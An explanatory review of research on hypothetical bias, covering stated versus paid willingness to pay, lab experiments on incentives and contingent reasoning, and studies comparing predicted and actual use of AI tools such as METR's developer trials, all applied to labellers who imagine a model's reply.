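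Some of the figures also measure different things. Many experiments only ask whether a person would buy at a set price. Kanya and colleagues compared those answers using odds ratios and got a pooled figure of 2.37. An odds ratio is often much larger than the matching ratio of percentages. Of the ten neighbours the woman asked for help with her furniture, nine said yes in January and five in May. The ratio of those numbers is 1.8, but the odds were 9 to 1 in January and 5 to 5 in May, so the odds ratio is 9.

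The result of a meta-analysis can depend on which ratios it includes and how it averages them. An earlier meta-analysis by List and Gallet (2001) included experiments that asked people what they would accept to give something up. Two ratios from one such study were at least 17 times the average of the others of that type, and that study had used different methods for the stated and the real amounts. Murphy and colleagues found that List and Gallet's result about this type of question depended on those two ratios. In Murphy and colleagues' own data, one study supplied 17 of the 83 ratios. When they averaged similar ratios within each study, so that no study could dominate, the mean rose from 2.60 to 3.26 and the median from 1.35 to 1.50.

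The type of good doesn't seem to explain much. List and Gallet found less bias for private goods than for public ones, Foster and Burrows found more, and Murphy and colleagues got different answers depending on which other variables they included. In Atozou and colleagues' larger set, the medians are 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public goods.

Studies also disagree about which way of asking produces less bias. Murphy and colleagues, and Penn and Hu, found less bias when people choose between options than when they name an amount. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite. In their data, methods that infer a person's maximum from a series of choices between products gave ratios about 27% higher than asking directly (11% as published, before correcting the logs). The categories don't quite match, because Murphy and colleagues counted simple yes-or-no votes as choices, while most of Schmidt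 and Bijmolt's indirect methods were more elaborate. Still, it would be rash to rely on either result.

Murphy and colleagues are most confident that the bias grows with the amount stated. Their model predicts almost no bias when people state $10, a ratio of 1.5 at $21.50 and a ratio of 2 at $32.50. Part of this growth probably comes from how the ratio is calculated. It is the stated amount divided by the paid amount, so an experiment in which the stated amount is high by chance will also have a high ratio. Schmidt and Bijmolt instead measured a product's value by the amount people paid, and found that an extra $100 raised the ratio by only about 5%. Their method errs in the opposite direction, because a paid amount that is high by chance lowers the ratio. The true effect is probably between the two estimates.

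The headline medians may also be a little low. Atozou and colleagues took 171 of their ratios from experiments that tried to reduce the bias, for example by warning people about it beforehand. The other 291 ratios have a median of 1.58.

Publication bias could push the figures the other way if journals prefer studies that find a large gap. Researchers look for it with a funnel plot, which plots each result against its precision. If small studies with little or no gap are missing, the plot is lopsided. Schmidt and Bijmolt's plot was symmetrical, and 22 of the 117 ratios they first collected came from unpublished work. But Kanya and colleagues saw signs of publication bias in their plot.

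Kanya and colleagues had a more basic complaint, that the stated and paid halves of an experiment often differ in more than whether the payment is real. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's data, for example, the ratio was about 50% higher in experiments where researchers ran practice auctions before the real one than in experiments that gave no introduction to the method. The practice may have taught people to bid less, in which case the hypothetical stakes did not cause the whole gap. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects definitions of hypothetical bias from the literature. Some cover any difference between stated and actual payments, and others cover only the part that the hypothetical setting causes.

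The paid amounts are not a perfect standard either. Hu told Crane that he takes them "with a grain of salt", because people may know they are in an experiment, and he thinks the true gap could be wider than twofold. Another early meta-analysis, by Carson and colleagues (1996), compared stated values for public goods with values inferred from behaviour outside the laboratory, such as what people spend on travelling to a park. The stated values were 11% lower on average. As Murphy and colleagues point out, such inferred values contain a lot of unexplained variation, so this is weak evidence against the experiments. But it shows that the size and even the direction of the gap depend on what one accepts as real behaviour.

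### Familiar and unfamiliar choices

In *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis*, Schläpfer and Fischhoff (2012) offer an explanation for the contradictions. Earlier researchers had tried to predict hypothetical bias with variables from the standard theory of stated preferences. But that theory doesn't cover hypothetical bias, so there is no particular reason why its variables should predict it. Schläpfer and Fischhoff added two variables from research on how people actually choose: how familiar the task is, and whether the situation offers cues about a sensible answer. These improved the models substantially.

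Their earlier working paper, *When Are Preferences Consistent?* (2010), sets out the idea behind this. Schläpfer and Fischhoff propose that people choose consistently only if the task is familiar or comes with cues that can stand in for familiarity, such as prices in a competitive market or recommendations from trusted, knowledgeable sources. This applies to both real and stated choices, and they show that either can be consistent when the condition holds.

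Familiarity and real payment tend to go together. A shopper who buys coffee has bought it before and can see what the other brands cost. A survey respondent who is asked what they would pay to protect a wetland has never bought anything like it, and no shop sells it. If the shopper's choices are more consistent than the respondent's, the reason may be familiarity rather than money. Some of what economists attribute to the lack of real payment could be due to an unfamiliar question.

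A 1987 study seems to fit. It found that people's stated values for pints of strawberries, a very familiar purchase, were consistent with what people did when they could really buy them. But Harrison and Rutström looked at the data in more detail and found mixed results, with an average overstatement of 58%.

On this account, a labeller who imagines using a model that doesn't exist yet is in a bad position, because the model is unfamiliar to everyone. She may know the task well and may have used older models, but studies of AI use would have to test whether such experience improves people's predictions. A developer could also give her cues, such as a few sample replies, an accuracy score or the opinion of a colleague who has tried an early version, which might help her as a price tag helps a shopper. With these cues she could better judge how often she would consult the model and how far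 she would trust it, but she still wouldn't know its answer to a particular question, such as one about grapefruit and simvastatin.

Familiarity with a product may not reduce the bias much. Schmidt and Bijmolt expected more bias for innovations than for established products, but found no difference once they controlled for other features of the experiments. This null result is fairly weak, because the ratio of stated to actual willingness to pay could still be anywhere from about 20% lower to 25% higher for innovations. They also expected less bias when people could inspect or test the product first. The ratio was actually higher in those experiments before adjustment, at about 1.8 against 1.5, and there was no clear difference after adjustment. If handling a product doesn't help people say what they would pay for it, letting a labeller try a model for ten minutes may not help much either.

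One of their results does point to familiarity as a factor. They sorted products by how much effort people put into searching and comparing before they buy. The ratio was about 45% higher for specialty goods, which take the most effort, than for everyday convenience goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people find specialty goods harder to assess because these are often more complex or less familiar. But at least six of the 29 specialty comparisons come from auctions of sports cards, where many bidders may have known the goods extremely well.

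Research on cheap talk, a remedy for hypothetical bias in which researchers tell people about the bias before they answer, gives some indirect support. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) cites studies in which cheap talk lowered stated amounts most among people who didn't know the product well. One would expect this if those people had less to base their answers on.

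Familiarity looks like a better predictor than the type of good, but the evidence comes from comparing studies that also differ in many other ways. These comparisons don't measure the effect of making the same task more familiar.

### From prices to answers

The payment experiments are a good model for a developer's test. She could randomly assign labellers to real or imagined access to the tool, give both groups the same questions and instructions, and compare what they write. Kanya and colleagues' complaint applies here. If the group with real access also gets a training session or more time, the comparison will mix the effect of the tool with the effect of those extras.

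Labellers have to predict some things that are close to what these experiments measure. Suppose labellers who imagine having a model say they would consult it on 70 questions out of 100, and labellers who have it consult it on 50. The ratio of predicted to actual use is 1.4. The payment experiments make it plausible that an error of this kind would be systematic and not just noise, because people tend to overstate how much they would give up when they only imagine giving it up. Checking a reply means giving up time and effort, so labellers may well overstate how much they would check too. But there is no reason to expect the same ratio. The 1.4 in the payment experiments comes from mugs, mosquito nets and nature reserves, and it varies even among those.

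A gap in amounts of money is also much easier to correct. An economist who knows that people overstate by 40% can divide their answers by 1.4, but a developer who knows that labellers imagine too much checking has no similar calculation for correcting a paragraph about simvastatin.

A ratio of averages also doesn't show whether any one person predicted correctly. If one man says $5 and would pay $15, and another says $15 and would pay $5, the ratio is exactly 1 and both are wrong by $10. These errors don't matter to an economist who wants the total value of a nature reserve, because they cancel. But a faithful target has to match person by person, so they still make the individual demonstrations wrong. In *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, Fitzgerald (2026) makes a related criticism of recent studies that found no significant difference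 between real and hypothetical stakes. He shows that their measures do not identify the biases that matter for experiments. For example, if hypothetical stakes add $3 to what people say they would pay for every mug, the averages are wrong but the difference between two mugs is right. If hypothetical stakes double every amount, the difference doubles too.

These studies differ from oversight most in what the person has to know. Someone who says what she would pay for a mug has the mug in front of her, or at least a full description, and has to predict only her own behaviour. Even when the product is a source of information, such as an encyclopaedia, the researcher asks only what she would pay for it. She might say $40 and pay $30, a ratio of 1.33, without knowing any of its contents. A labeller who only imagines having the encyclopaedia would need to know those contents.

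## Laboratory experiments: do real stakes or real information change choices?

The payment experiments test what happens when people don't have to pay. A person who imagines using a tool also hasn't seen what it would return, and either problem could make her answer wrong. She may be careless or flatter herself because nothing depends on her answer, or she may try hard and still be unable to reason from an event that hasn't happened. Higher pay might reduce carelessness, but it wouldn't help someone who can't work out what she would do after reading a reply she hasn't seen. Economists have tested these explanations separately by changing either the stakes or people's information while keeping the other the same.

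### What money changes

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies in which researchers varied how much people could earn by doing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. Money often made answers less scattered, probably because fewer people answered without thinking. Any effect usually came from adding a small reward where there had been none. Raising a small reward to a large one more often changed nothing.

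Paying people for performance helps most on tasks where extra effort improves the result. In one of the studies, people had to recall items from a list of 28 controls that an accountant might look for when auditing a firm. Those who received a flat fee recalled 9.8 on average, while those who earned 10 cents an item, with a bonus for the best performers, recalled 12.0. When people only had to recognise the items on a new list, those on the flat fee scored 15.8 and those paid by performance scored 16.3.

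Trying harder can also make people less accurate. In another study, people predicted which of 20 students had won honours, and some had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Those who were unpaid generally used the formula and got 66% right, while those who earned 10 cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63%. A labeller with a reliable model also has to choose between following it and trusting her own judgement, so higher stakes might change how she uses the model without improving her answers.

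Camerer and Hogarth found that in choices with no right answer, such as how much money to share with a stranger, people are more generous and take more risks when the money is imaginary. They suggest that people like to look generous and bold, and that this wish influences their choices less when the money is real. Similarly, a labeller who imagines that she would check every source may be flattering herself.

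Camerer and Hogarth's review is informal. They included many studies because they knew of them. They also counted results instead of pooling them, so they could have missed effects too small for any single study to detect. They found that in a few experiments, one session of experience had about the same effect as at least tripling the rewards.

### Imaginary gambles and real ones

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) tested whether people know how cautious they would be with large sums. They gave people a list of ten choices between a safe gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. Each gamble had a 10% chance of paying its higher amount in the first row, and this chance rose by 10 percentage points per row, reaching 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would pick the safe gamble in the first four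 rows and the risky one in the other six, so more than four safe choices indicates caution. Afterward, the researchers picked one row at random and played the chosen gamble for money.

Holt and Laury then multiplied all the amounts by 20, 50 or 90. At 90 times the original, the safe gamble paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. The people in the table below filled in the list with the larger amounts twice, first for imaginary money and then for cash.

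| Size of payoffs | People | Safe choices, imaginary money | Safe choices, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

With the original small payoffs, the same groups had made between 5.0 and 5.3 safe choices. Raising the payoffs made people much more cautious when the money was real but barely changed their behaviour when it was imaginary. At 90 times the original payoffs, six of the 18 people refused any chance of ending up with only $9. Holt and Laury conclude that people facing hypothetical choices "cannot imagine how they would actually behave under high incentive conditions".

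The conclusion is too strong for the smaller sums. Of the 93 people in the 20-times group, 44 made more safe choices when the money was real, 42 made the same number, and 7 made fewer. The experiment is still good evidence that some people failed to predict their own choices, because everyone knew all the amounts and chances.

Harrison and colleagues (2005), in a comment also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected to the order of the tasks. People always faced the small real payoffs first, then the large imaginary ones, then the large real ones, so the order could have caused some of the added caution. Holt and Laury's data allow a partial check, because some people in the 20-times sessions saw only one version of the larger list, directly after the small one. The published averages imply about 6.3 safe choices for the 57 people who saw only the real version and about 5.3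 for the 25 who saw only the imaginary one. The difference is again about one choice, although 25 people is a small group.

The gap is much harder to find with ordinary sums. In field tests in Honduras, Nigeria and Spain that used a shorter version of Holt and Laury's list, paying people made no difference to their choices. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for choices between sums of money at different dates. Paid and unpaid people mostly made the same choices across a laboratory experiment in Spain, a field experiment in Nigeria and an online study.

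Brañas-Garza and colleagues also tried paying only one randomly chosen participant in ten, and found that this was not a good substitute for paying everyone. This result gives developers a reason to test similar methods before relying on them to keep labellers honest. One such method would be to carry out a random tenth of labellers' choices, for example by making them use the real tool as often as they said they would.

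### A month's income for a right answer

Money has even less effect on errors of reasoning. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave reasoning problems to 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions with no bonus, then two of a different type for a bonus of about either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

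One of the problems, the Wason selection task, is a simple test of contingent reasoning. A friend claims that every card in his deck with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the student has to turn over only those that could prove him wrong. The right cards are the 8, which might be brown on the other side, and the brown card, which might have an even number. Many people turn over the green card, which can't break the rule whatever is on its other side. To choose correctly, the student has to work out what she would learn from each card before seeing its other side.

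Students with the chance of a $130 bonus spent 39% longer on their questions, averaged across all tasks. But on the card problem, 19% of students succeeded with the small bonus and 14% with the large one. On an easier version, in which they had to enforce a drinking age in a bar, the figures were 59% and 62%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The data rule out an improvement of more than 3 percentage points on the card problem, but not one of up to 14 points on the bar version.

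The large bonus clearly helped only on trick questions where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, raising the success rate from 38% to about 48%. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10, but the answer is 5. A student who slows down can easily see that 10 is wrong, but may still misunderstand the card problem after thinking about it for longer. Enke and colleagues similarly conclude that most of the problems required the right way of looking at them more than effort.

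Students also had little idea how badly they were doing. They rated their confidence in their answers to the card and bar problems at an average of 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, and higher stakes barely changed that rating.

Experts also tended to overestimate how much bonuses would improve the students' performance, even though they had seen results from the same tasks without a bonus. Before publishing, Enke and colleagues showed 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students those results and asked them to predict performance with the small and large bonuses, offering $100 for the best set of predictions. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. More than half of their predictions fell outside the margin of error around the true results, and 90% of those were too high.

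### A vote that counts only in a tie

In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) changed what people could see. They asked people to vote together with two computers on the colour of a hidden ball. The computers' votes depended on the colour, and people knew the rules the computers followed. With made-up numbers that keep the sums simple, a round works like this:

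1. The ball has a 70% chance of being red and a 30% chance of being blue.
2. If it is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each computer votes red or blue with equal chance.
3. The person votes without seeing the ball or the computers' votes.
4. She earns $2 if the majority names the right colour, and nothing otherwise.

She should vote blue, even though the ball is probably red, because her vote makes a difference only when the computers cast different votes, and that happens only when the ball is blue. With these numbers, voting blue wins 92.5% of the time and earns $1.85 on average, while voting red wins 77.5% of the time and earns $1.55.

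To see this, she has to imagine a tie that may never happen and work out what it would tell her about the ball. In another version of the experiment, people saw the computers' votes before casting their own. When the computers disagreed, people could see the tie and only had to recognize what it told them about the ball.

About 76% of people consistently made the best choice when they could see the votes, according to a summary in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019). When they then had to vote without seeing them, only about 22% did. So at least 54% of people stopped making the best choice, although it had not changed.

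Practice with the real event didn't teach most people to imagine it. In an earlier, 2012 version of the paper, Esponda and Vespa report that the mistake persisted despite both experience and hints that a vote matters only in a tie. Between 50% and 80% of people failed to vote in the best way, depending on how much feedback they got about their results.

### One company or two

The company-purchase experiment by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues shows how much of the difficulty comes from uncertainty itself. A participant offers a price p for a company of value v. If p is at least v, she buys the company and earns 1.5v − p points. Otherwise, she earns nothing. She knows the company is worth either 20 or 120, with equal chance, but not which.

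Only two prices are worth considering, because any other price costs more than it needs to or misses a profitable sale.

| Price offered | If the company is worth 20 | If the company is worth 120 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | earns 10 | no sale, earns 0 | 5 |
| 120 | loses 90 | earns 60 | −15 |

Unless she loves risk, she should offer 20. Many people offer 120 or something in between.

The researchers then removed the uncertainty without changing the arithmetic. In the certain version, two companies are for sale, one worth 20 and the other worth 120, and a single price applies to both. A price of 20 buys only the cheaper company and earns 10. A price of 120 buys both, losing 90 on the cheaper company and gaining 60 on the other, for a total loss of 30. These totals are twice the averages in the table, so the researchers doubled the points in the uncertain version to make the two versions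 equally rewarding. In a third version, the person buys a single company and knows its value, so she should offer that value.

In the versions with two values, the best price was the lower value for 20 rounds and then the higher value for five. With values of 52 and 58, for example, offering 58 in the certain version earns 49 points and offering 52 earns 26. People got no feedback. The researchers counted someone as successful only if she chose the best price in the last five of the 20 rounds and in all five later rounds. For the version with one known value, they looked at the last ten rounds.

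When the company might have had either of two values, 19.7% of people succeeded. With two companies of known value, 41.5% succeeded, and with one company of known value, 62.6% did. About half of the difference between 19.7% and 62.6% therefore comes from uncertainty, and the other half comes from having to think about two values at once.

People who enjoy risk could reasonably have offered 120 in the uncertain version, which would make the gap look too large. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues tested this by offering people the equivalent gambles directly. About 70% turned down every risky gamble, and allowing for these choices hardly changed the gap. In the last five rounds, the higher price was best however much a person liked risk. In the uncertain version, 47.9% of people chose correctly all five times, compared with 65% in the certain one.

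The researchers also asked people to write advice for a future participant, and paid them if it proved useful. With two certain companies, 52.5% mentioned all four combinations of price and value, compared with 26.6% with one uncertain company. Most people in the uncertain version apparently didn't go through the possibilities, although there were only two values and both were on the screen.

Starting with 25 rounds on single companies of known value helped a little, and 27.8% of people then succeeded in the uncertain version. Real money seems to help even less. In an older experiment with a similar company problem, included in Camerer and Hogarth's review, bidding for real money didn't improve people's bids.

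### How much weight an imagined message gets

A model's reply carries information, and economists have tested how people treat information they haven't received. Suppose a labeller thinks grapefruit juice is equally likely to be safe or unsafe with simvastatin, and knows that a model answers such questions correctly 90% of the time. If the model's answer is "unsafe", she should be 90% sure that the juice is unsafe. If she is asked beforehand how sure that answer would make her, she should also say 90%.

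*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) tested whether the two answers agree. It separated the effect of reasoning about a message that hasn't arrived from the effect of comparing several possible messages at once. A later version of the paper reports that people treat hypothetical messages as less informative than messages they have received. The labeller might therefore predict that the reply would make her 75% sure, then be 90% sure once she received it.

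This is the closest laboratory match to a labeller imagining a model's reply, and it applies even when someone tells her exactly what the reply would be. She may stick too closely to her own view and so understate how much the model would have changed her mind. She may also write down her own guess with the confidence of a good model, and the two errors would work against each other. No experiment has shown which is larger in labelling.

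### Where people predict themselves well

When a researcher spells out an event, people can often say accurately what they would do. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10 and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. The researcher can show the second player the offer and ask for her decision. With the strategy method, the researcher instead asks her in advance what she would do for each possible offer, then carries out her decision for the offer she actually gets.

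Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, collected 29 comparisons between choices people made in advance for each possible event and choices they made after an event had happened. Sixteen found no difference, which is a good record for the advance choices, but the other 13 found a difference or had mixed results.

One likely reason people can do this but fail at voting with two computers is that the second player doesn't have to infer anything hidden from an offer of $2, and the researcher shows her every possible offer. In the voting experiment, people had to pick out the important event themselves and then work out what it revealed. A labeller could probably say quite accurately what she would write if the model replied "avoid the juice" and what she would write if it replied "a small glass is fine". The strategy method is therefore some evidence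 that people can predict how they would use a reply, but not that they can predict the reply itself.

Survey answers can also come close to behaviour outside the laboratory. Some Swiss towns used to decide by secret ballot whether individual immigrants could become citizens, and voters received a leaflet about each applicant. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared the results of these votes with survey answers about invented applicants. In the best survey design, which showed two applicants side by side, the estimated effects of characteristics such as country of origin were on average within 2 percentage points of their effects in the real votes.

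Nothing depended on the survey answers, so this is strong evidence that imaginary stakes don't necessarily make a prediction inaccurate. But the respondents had similar information to the voters. As with the payment ratios, the comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show that any one person predicted her own vote. It also might not reveal an error that raised support for every applicant equally.

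### Which failure an imagined reply resembles

A labeller who has to imagine a model's reply is more like the subjects who couldn't see the votes than like those who chose between imaginary gambles. She usually has something at stake already, because she is paid and the developer will train on her answer. Raising her pay would probably do little, judging by the students in Nairobi. Real access would let her see the reply, and in Esponda and Vespa's experiment, seeing the votes made a far larger difference than higher pay did for the students.

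Stakes could still affect how carefully a labeller checks. Checking is slow and fairly dull, and Camerer and Hogarth found that pay improves this kind of work. If she imagines checking more than she really would, asking her to do the checks she describes might correct her overestimate.

The labeller has less to reason from than anyone in these experiments. The company buyer knew both possible values and the voter knew the computers' rules, so either could have found the best choice by reasoning perfectly. A labeller who reasons perfectly still lacks the reply, for the reasons given in the theory section. Her task is more like bidding for a company without knowing what values it might have, so training in contingent reasoning would help her less than it would help the voter.

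In another respect, the labeller's position is better. Researchers choose problems in which the obvious answer is wrong, because those problems reveal the mistake they want to study, but many labelling questions aren't like that. If a labeller would fix a typo the same way regardless of the model's reply, she doesn't need to imagine that reply. So the 22% from the voting experiment and the 19.7% from the company experiment are not estimates of the share of imagined demonstrations that would be faithful.

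Most of these experiments also score people against the best possible choice, which doesn't test whether a target is faithful. The gambles and the votes are more useful here because many people chose under both conditions, so the results show how often their choices changed as well as how often they were wrong.

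## Studies comparing predicted and actual use of AI

A few recent studies come closer to the labeller's position than the laboratory experiments, in which nobody had to imagine using a language model. Researchers asked people how often they would use an AI system, or how much it would help, and measured what happened when people had one. Most of these studies measured frequency or time, so they show more about whether people can predict their own habits than about whether they can predict an answer.

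### How often people use the chatbot

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants in total. The studies used 12 types of task, each with an easy and a harder version, and all 24 tasks take less than five minutes without help. For example, the easy version of one task was to add 27 and 56, and the harder version was to add seven numbers. Another task was to write one sentence about a water bottle, or five in the harder version.

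In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each. A chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared below the answer box, and they could use or ignore it. The researchers counted anyone who sent it at least one message as having used it. The predictions came from a separate sample, who read the tasks without doing them and said whether they would prefer to complete each one independently or with the help of an AI model.

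People asked whether they would want AI chose it for 33% of the tasks, but people who had the chatbot used it on 47%. The figures were 20% and 38% on the easy versions, and 46% and 57% on the harder ones. For five of the tasks, an average of only 2.3% said they would want AI, yet at least 21% of those who had the chatbot used it on each.

Stated use here was only 0.7 times actual use. I would have expected people to overstate their use, since being told to imagine having a model puts it on their minds. People do overstate in the payment experiments, where they typically say they would pay about 1.4 times what they actually pay.

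Part of the 14-point gap may come from the wording of the question. The people who stated a preference had no chatbot in front of them, and nobody asked them what they would do if they had. Someone may prefer to add 27 and 56 himself but know that he would click on a chatbot if it were on the page. One participant who did use the chatbot explained, "I used AI because it was there." The gap therefore doesn't measure only how badly people predict their own behavior.

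The count of actual use is also broad, because it includes people who already had an answer and asked the chatbot to check it, or who were curious about what it would write. Nobody's pay depended on being right, either. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake, so a labeller whose pay depends on quality might use the chatbot less than these participants did.

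About 17.5% of the people with the chatbot used it on all four tasks, and 20.7% never used it. When Yu and colleagues excluded both groups, actual use was still clearly higher than stated use, but the gap was no longer clearly larger on easy tasks. They suggest that the larger gap on easy tasks was partly due to people who used AI for everything without much thought.

Different people made the predictions and the decisions, so the averages also don't show how many individual decisions a prediction would get wrong. If the same people had done both, the two rates mean that predictions and decisions could have differed on anywhere from 14 to 80 tasks in 100. The expected number would be 49 if people's stated preferences were unrelated to what they did. The range of possible mismatches matters more for a demonstration than the difference between the averages.

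However, a labeller who wrongly predicts whether she would consult a chatbot often still writes the right demonstration. If she imagines adding 27 and 56 in her head but would actually ask a chatbot, she still writes 83. If she makes the same mistake about a one-sentence review of a water bottle, her demonstration will usually be wrong, because she and the chatbot would rarely write the same sentence.

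Misjudged use also matters if a labeller writes queries now for a model to answer later. The labeller from the theory section is right 60% of the time alone and 90% of the time when she consults. If she prepares queries for 33 questions out of 100 but would have consulted on 47, she would get about 70 right on average instead of 74. That loss is small compared with the loss from having no replies.

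### Predicted and actual time

In the second study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take and how much effort they would need, while 1,001 people did the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned the second group to work alone or with the chatbot, and those with the chatbot had to send it at least one message. About half of the 600 made predictions about working with AI, and the rest about working with help from another, highly intelligent participant.

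| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People predicted their unaided time accurately on average, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they expected. The actual saving from using AI was 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. AI saved well over a minute on the longer product review but made people about 10 seconds slower on the easy tasks.

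People spent most of the time writing prompts (48.7 seconds on average) and dealing with the replies (37.6 seconds). A faster model would hardly have helped, though shorter or clearer answers might have. People apparently imagined getting the answer but overlooked most of their own work in prompting and reading. They expected human help to save only about 11 seconds, much less than they expected AI to save.

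A labeller who thinks reading and checking a reply takes almost no time has another reason to overestimate how much checking she would do. This is an inference from the times, since Yu and colleagues didn't ask people how carefully they would check.

The errors were reversed for effort. People correctly expected working with AI to feel easy, but they overestimated how hard the tasks would feel alone. AI reduced effort by 0.62 points, less than the predicted 0.90, so using it isn't necessarily a mistake even when it saves no time.

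Yu and colleagues think people use AI so much partly because they overestimate how much time it will save. Their data support this as a partial explanation at best. Judging by the published figures, people expected to need about 69 seconds alone and 31 with AI on easy tasks, yet the same people said they would prefer AI on only a fifth of those tasks. Since they already expected AI to save time when they said they would rather work alone, something else must have led the people with the chatbot to use it more, such as its place on the page or a wish to avoid effort.

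In the second study, 307 people were in both samples, which is more than half of those who made predictions. Anyone who did the tasks first would have had an advantage in predicting them, and anyone who predicted first would have already seen some of the material when they did the tasks. Because of this overlap, the 2,691 participants are at most 2,384 different people.

The same team reports a similar experiment in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 401 people made predictions and 836 did the tasks. People again predicted their unaided times accurately, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. This time, AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks.

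It is safer to treat this study as related work than as an independent replication. Both papers list the same ethics approval, participants in both came from the same website, and neither paper mentions the other or explains whether anyone took part in both. The data can't be identical, though, because the sample sizes differ and so do some of the tasks (people had to name ten Olympic medallists instead of five).

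In one of the experiment's tasks, people read a short logical argument and had to find another with the same structure. They expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but the task took nearly two minutes longer with it. This was because GPT-4o tended to give long answers full of logical notation, which people had not foreseen and had to work out. One user complained that the explanation was "getting a bit abstruse".

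### Developers who forecast their own work

Short tasks on a survey website are a long way from skilled work. The best-known study of skilled workers is a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers and collected 246 tasks that averaged two hours each. The developers worked on large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each task went through the same steps:

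1. The developer described a real piece of work, such as a bug to fix.
2. He forecast how long it would take him with AI and without it.
3. The researchers drew at random whether he could use AI on that task.
4. He did the work and recorded his time.

Here the same person predicted and acted, on the same task, which neither of the experiments by Yu and colleagues can offer.

The developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24% on average, but it increased their time by 19%. At these rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take almost two hours and 25 minutes with it, rather than the predicted time of about an hour and a half. Among outside experts, 34 economists forecast savings of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists forecast 38%, although they could earn money for accuracy.

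On tasks where AI was allowed, developers were free to ignore it whenever it didn't help, which would have avoided a slowdown, but they used it on most of these tasks. Becker and colleagues list overoptimism as one likely cause of the slowdown, along with the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, which left AI less to add. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

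The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so developers could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged the tool's effect. A labeller might similarly know which questions are hard and still misjudge how much a model would help her with them.

This trial is now dated because it tested the tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. It was also small, and one reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates only a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed such work down in general. The forecast saving of 24% was still well outside the 95% interval for these developers, which ran from 2% to 39% more time.

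METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and described the trial's problems in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the original developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

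The numbers are hard to interpret because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR that they withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks he was assigned to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes the true saving is larger than its estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

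A milder version of this problem also affected the first trial. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he didn't submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. The trial therefore didn't test developers' predictions about the tasks on which they expected the most from AI, though those predictions may have been right.

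Weak evidence suggests that developers can at least tell where AI will help more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's later data, found that AI saved 6% of the time across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had forecast it would shorten substantially. The developers made these forecasts before they knew whether they could use AI. The result has the same selection problem as METR's own estimates, and 12% is still a small saving for tasks that were supposed to be much faster.

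METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, avoids the selection problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment compares two kinds of real access, so it can't show whether people with no model would have predicted either result. It does show how quickly a prediction can go out of date. Someone who knew exactly how much Opus 4.6 would help her, and expected the same from Fable 5, would have been wrong by a factor of 1.8.

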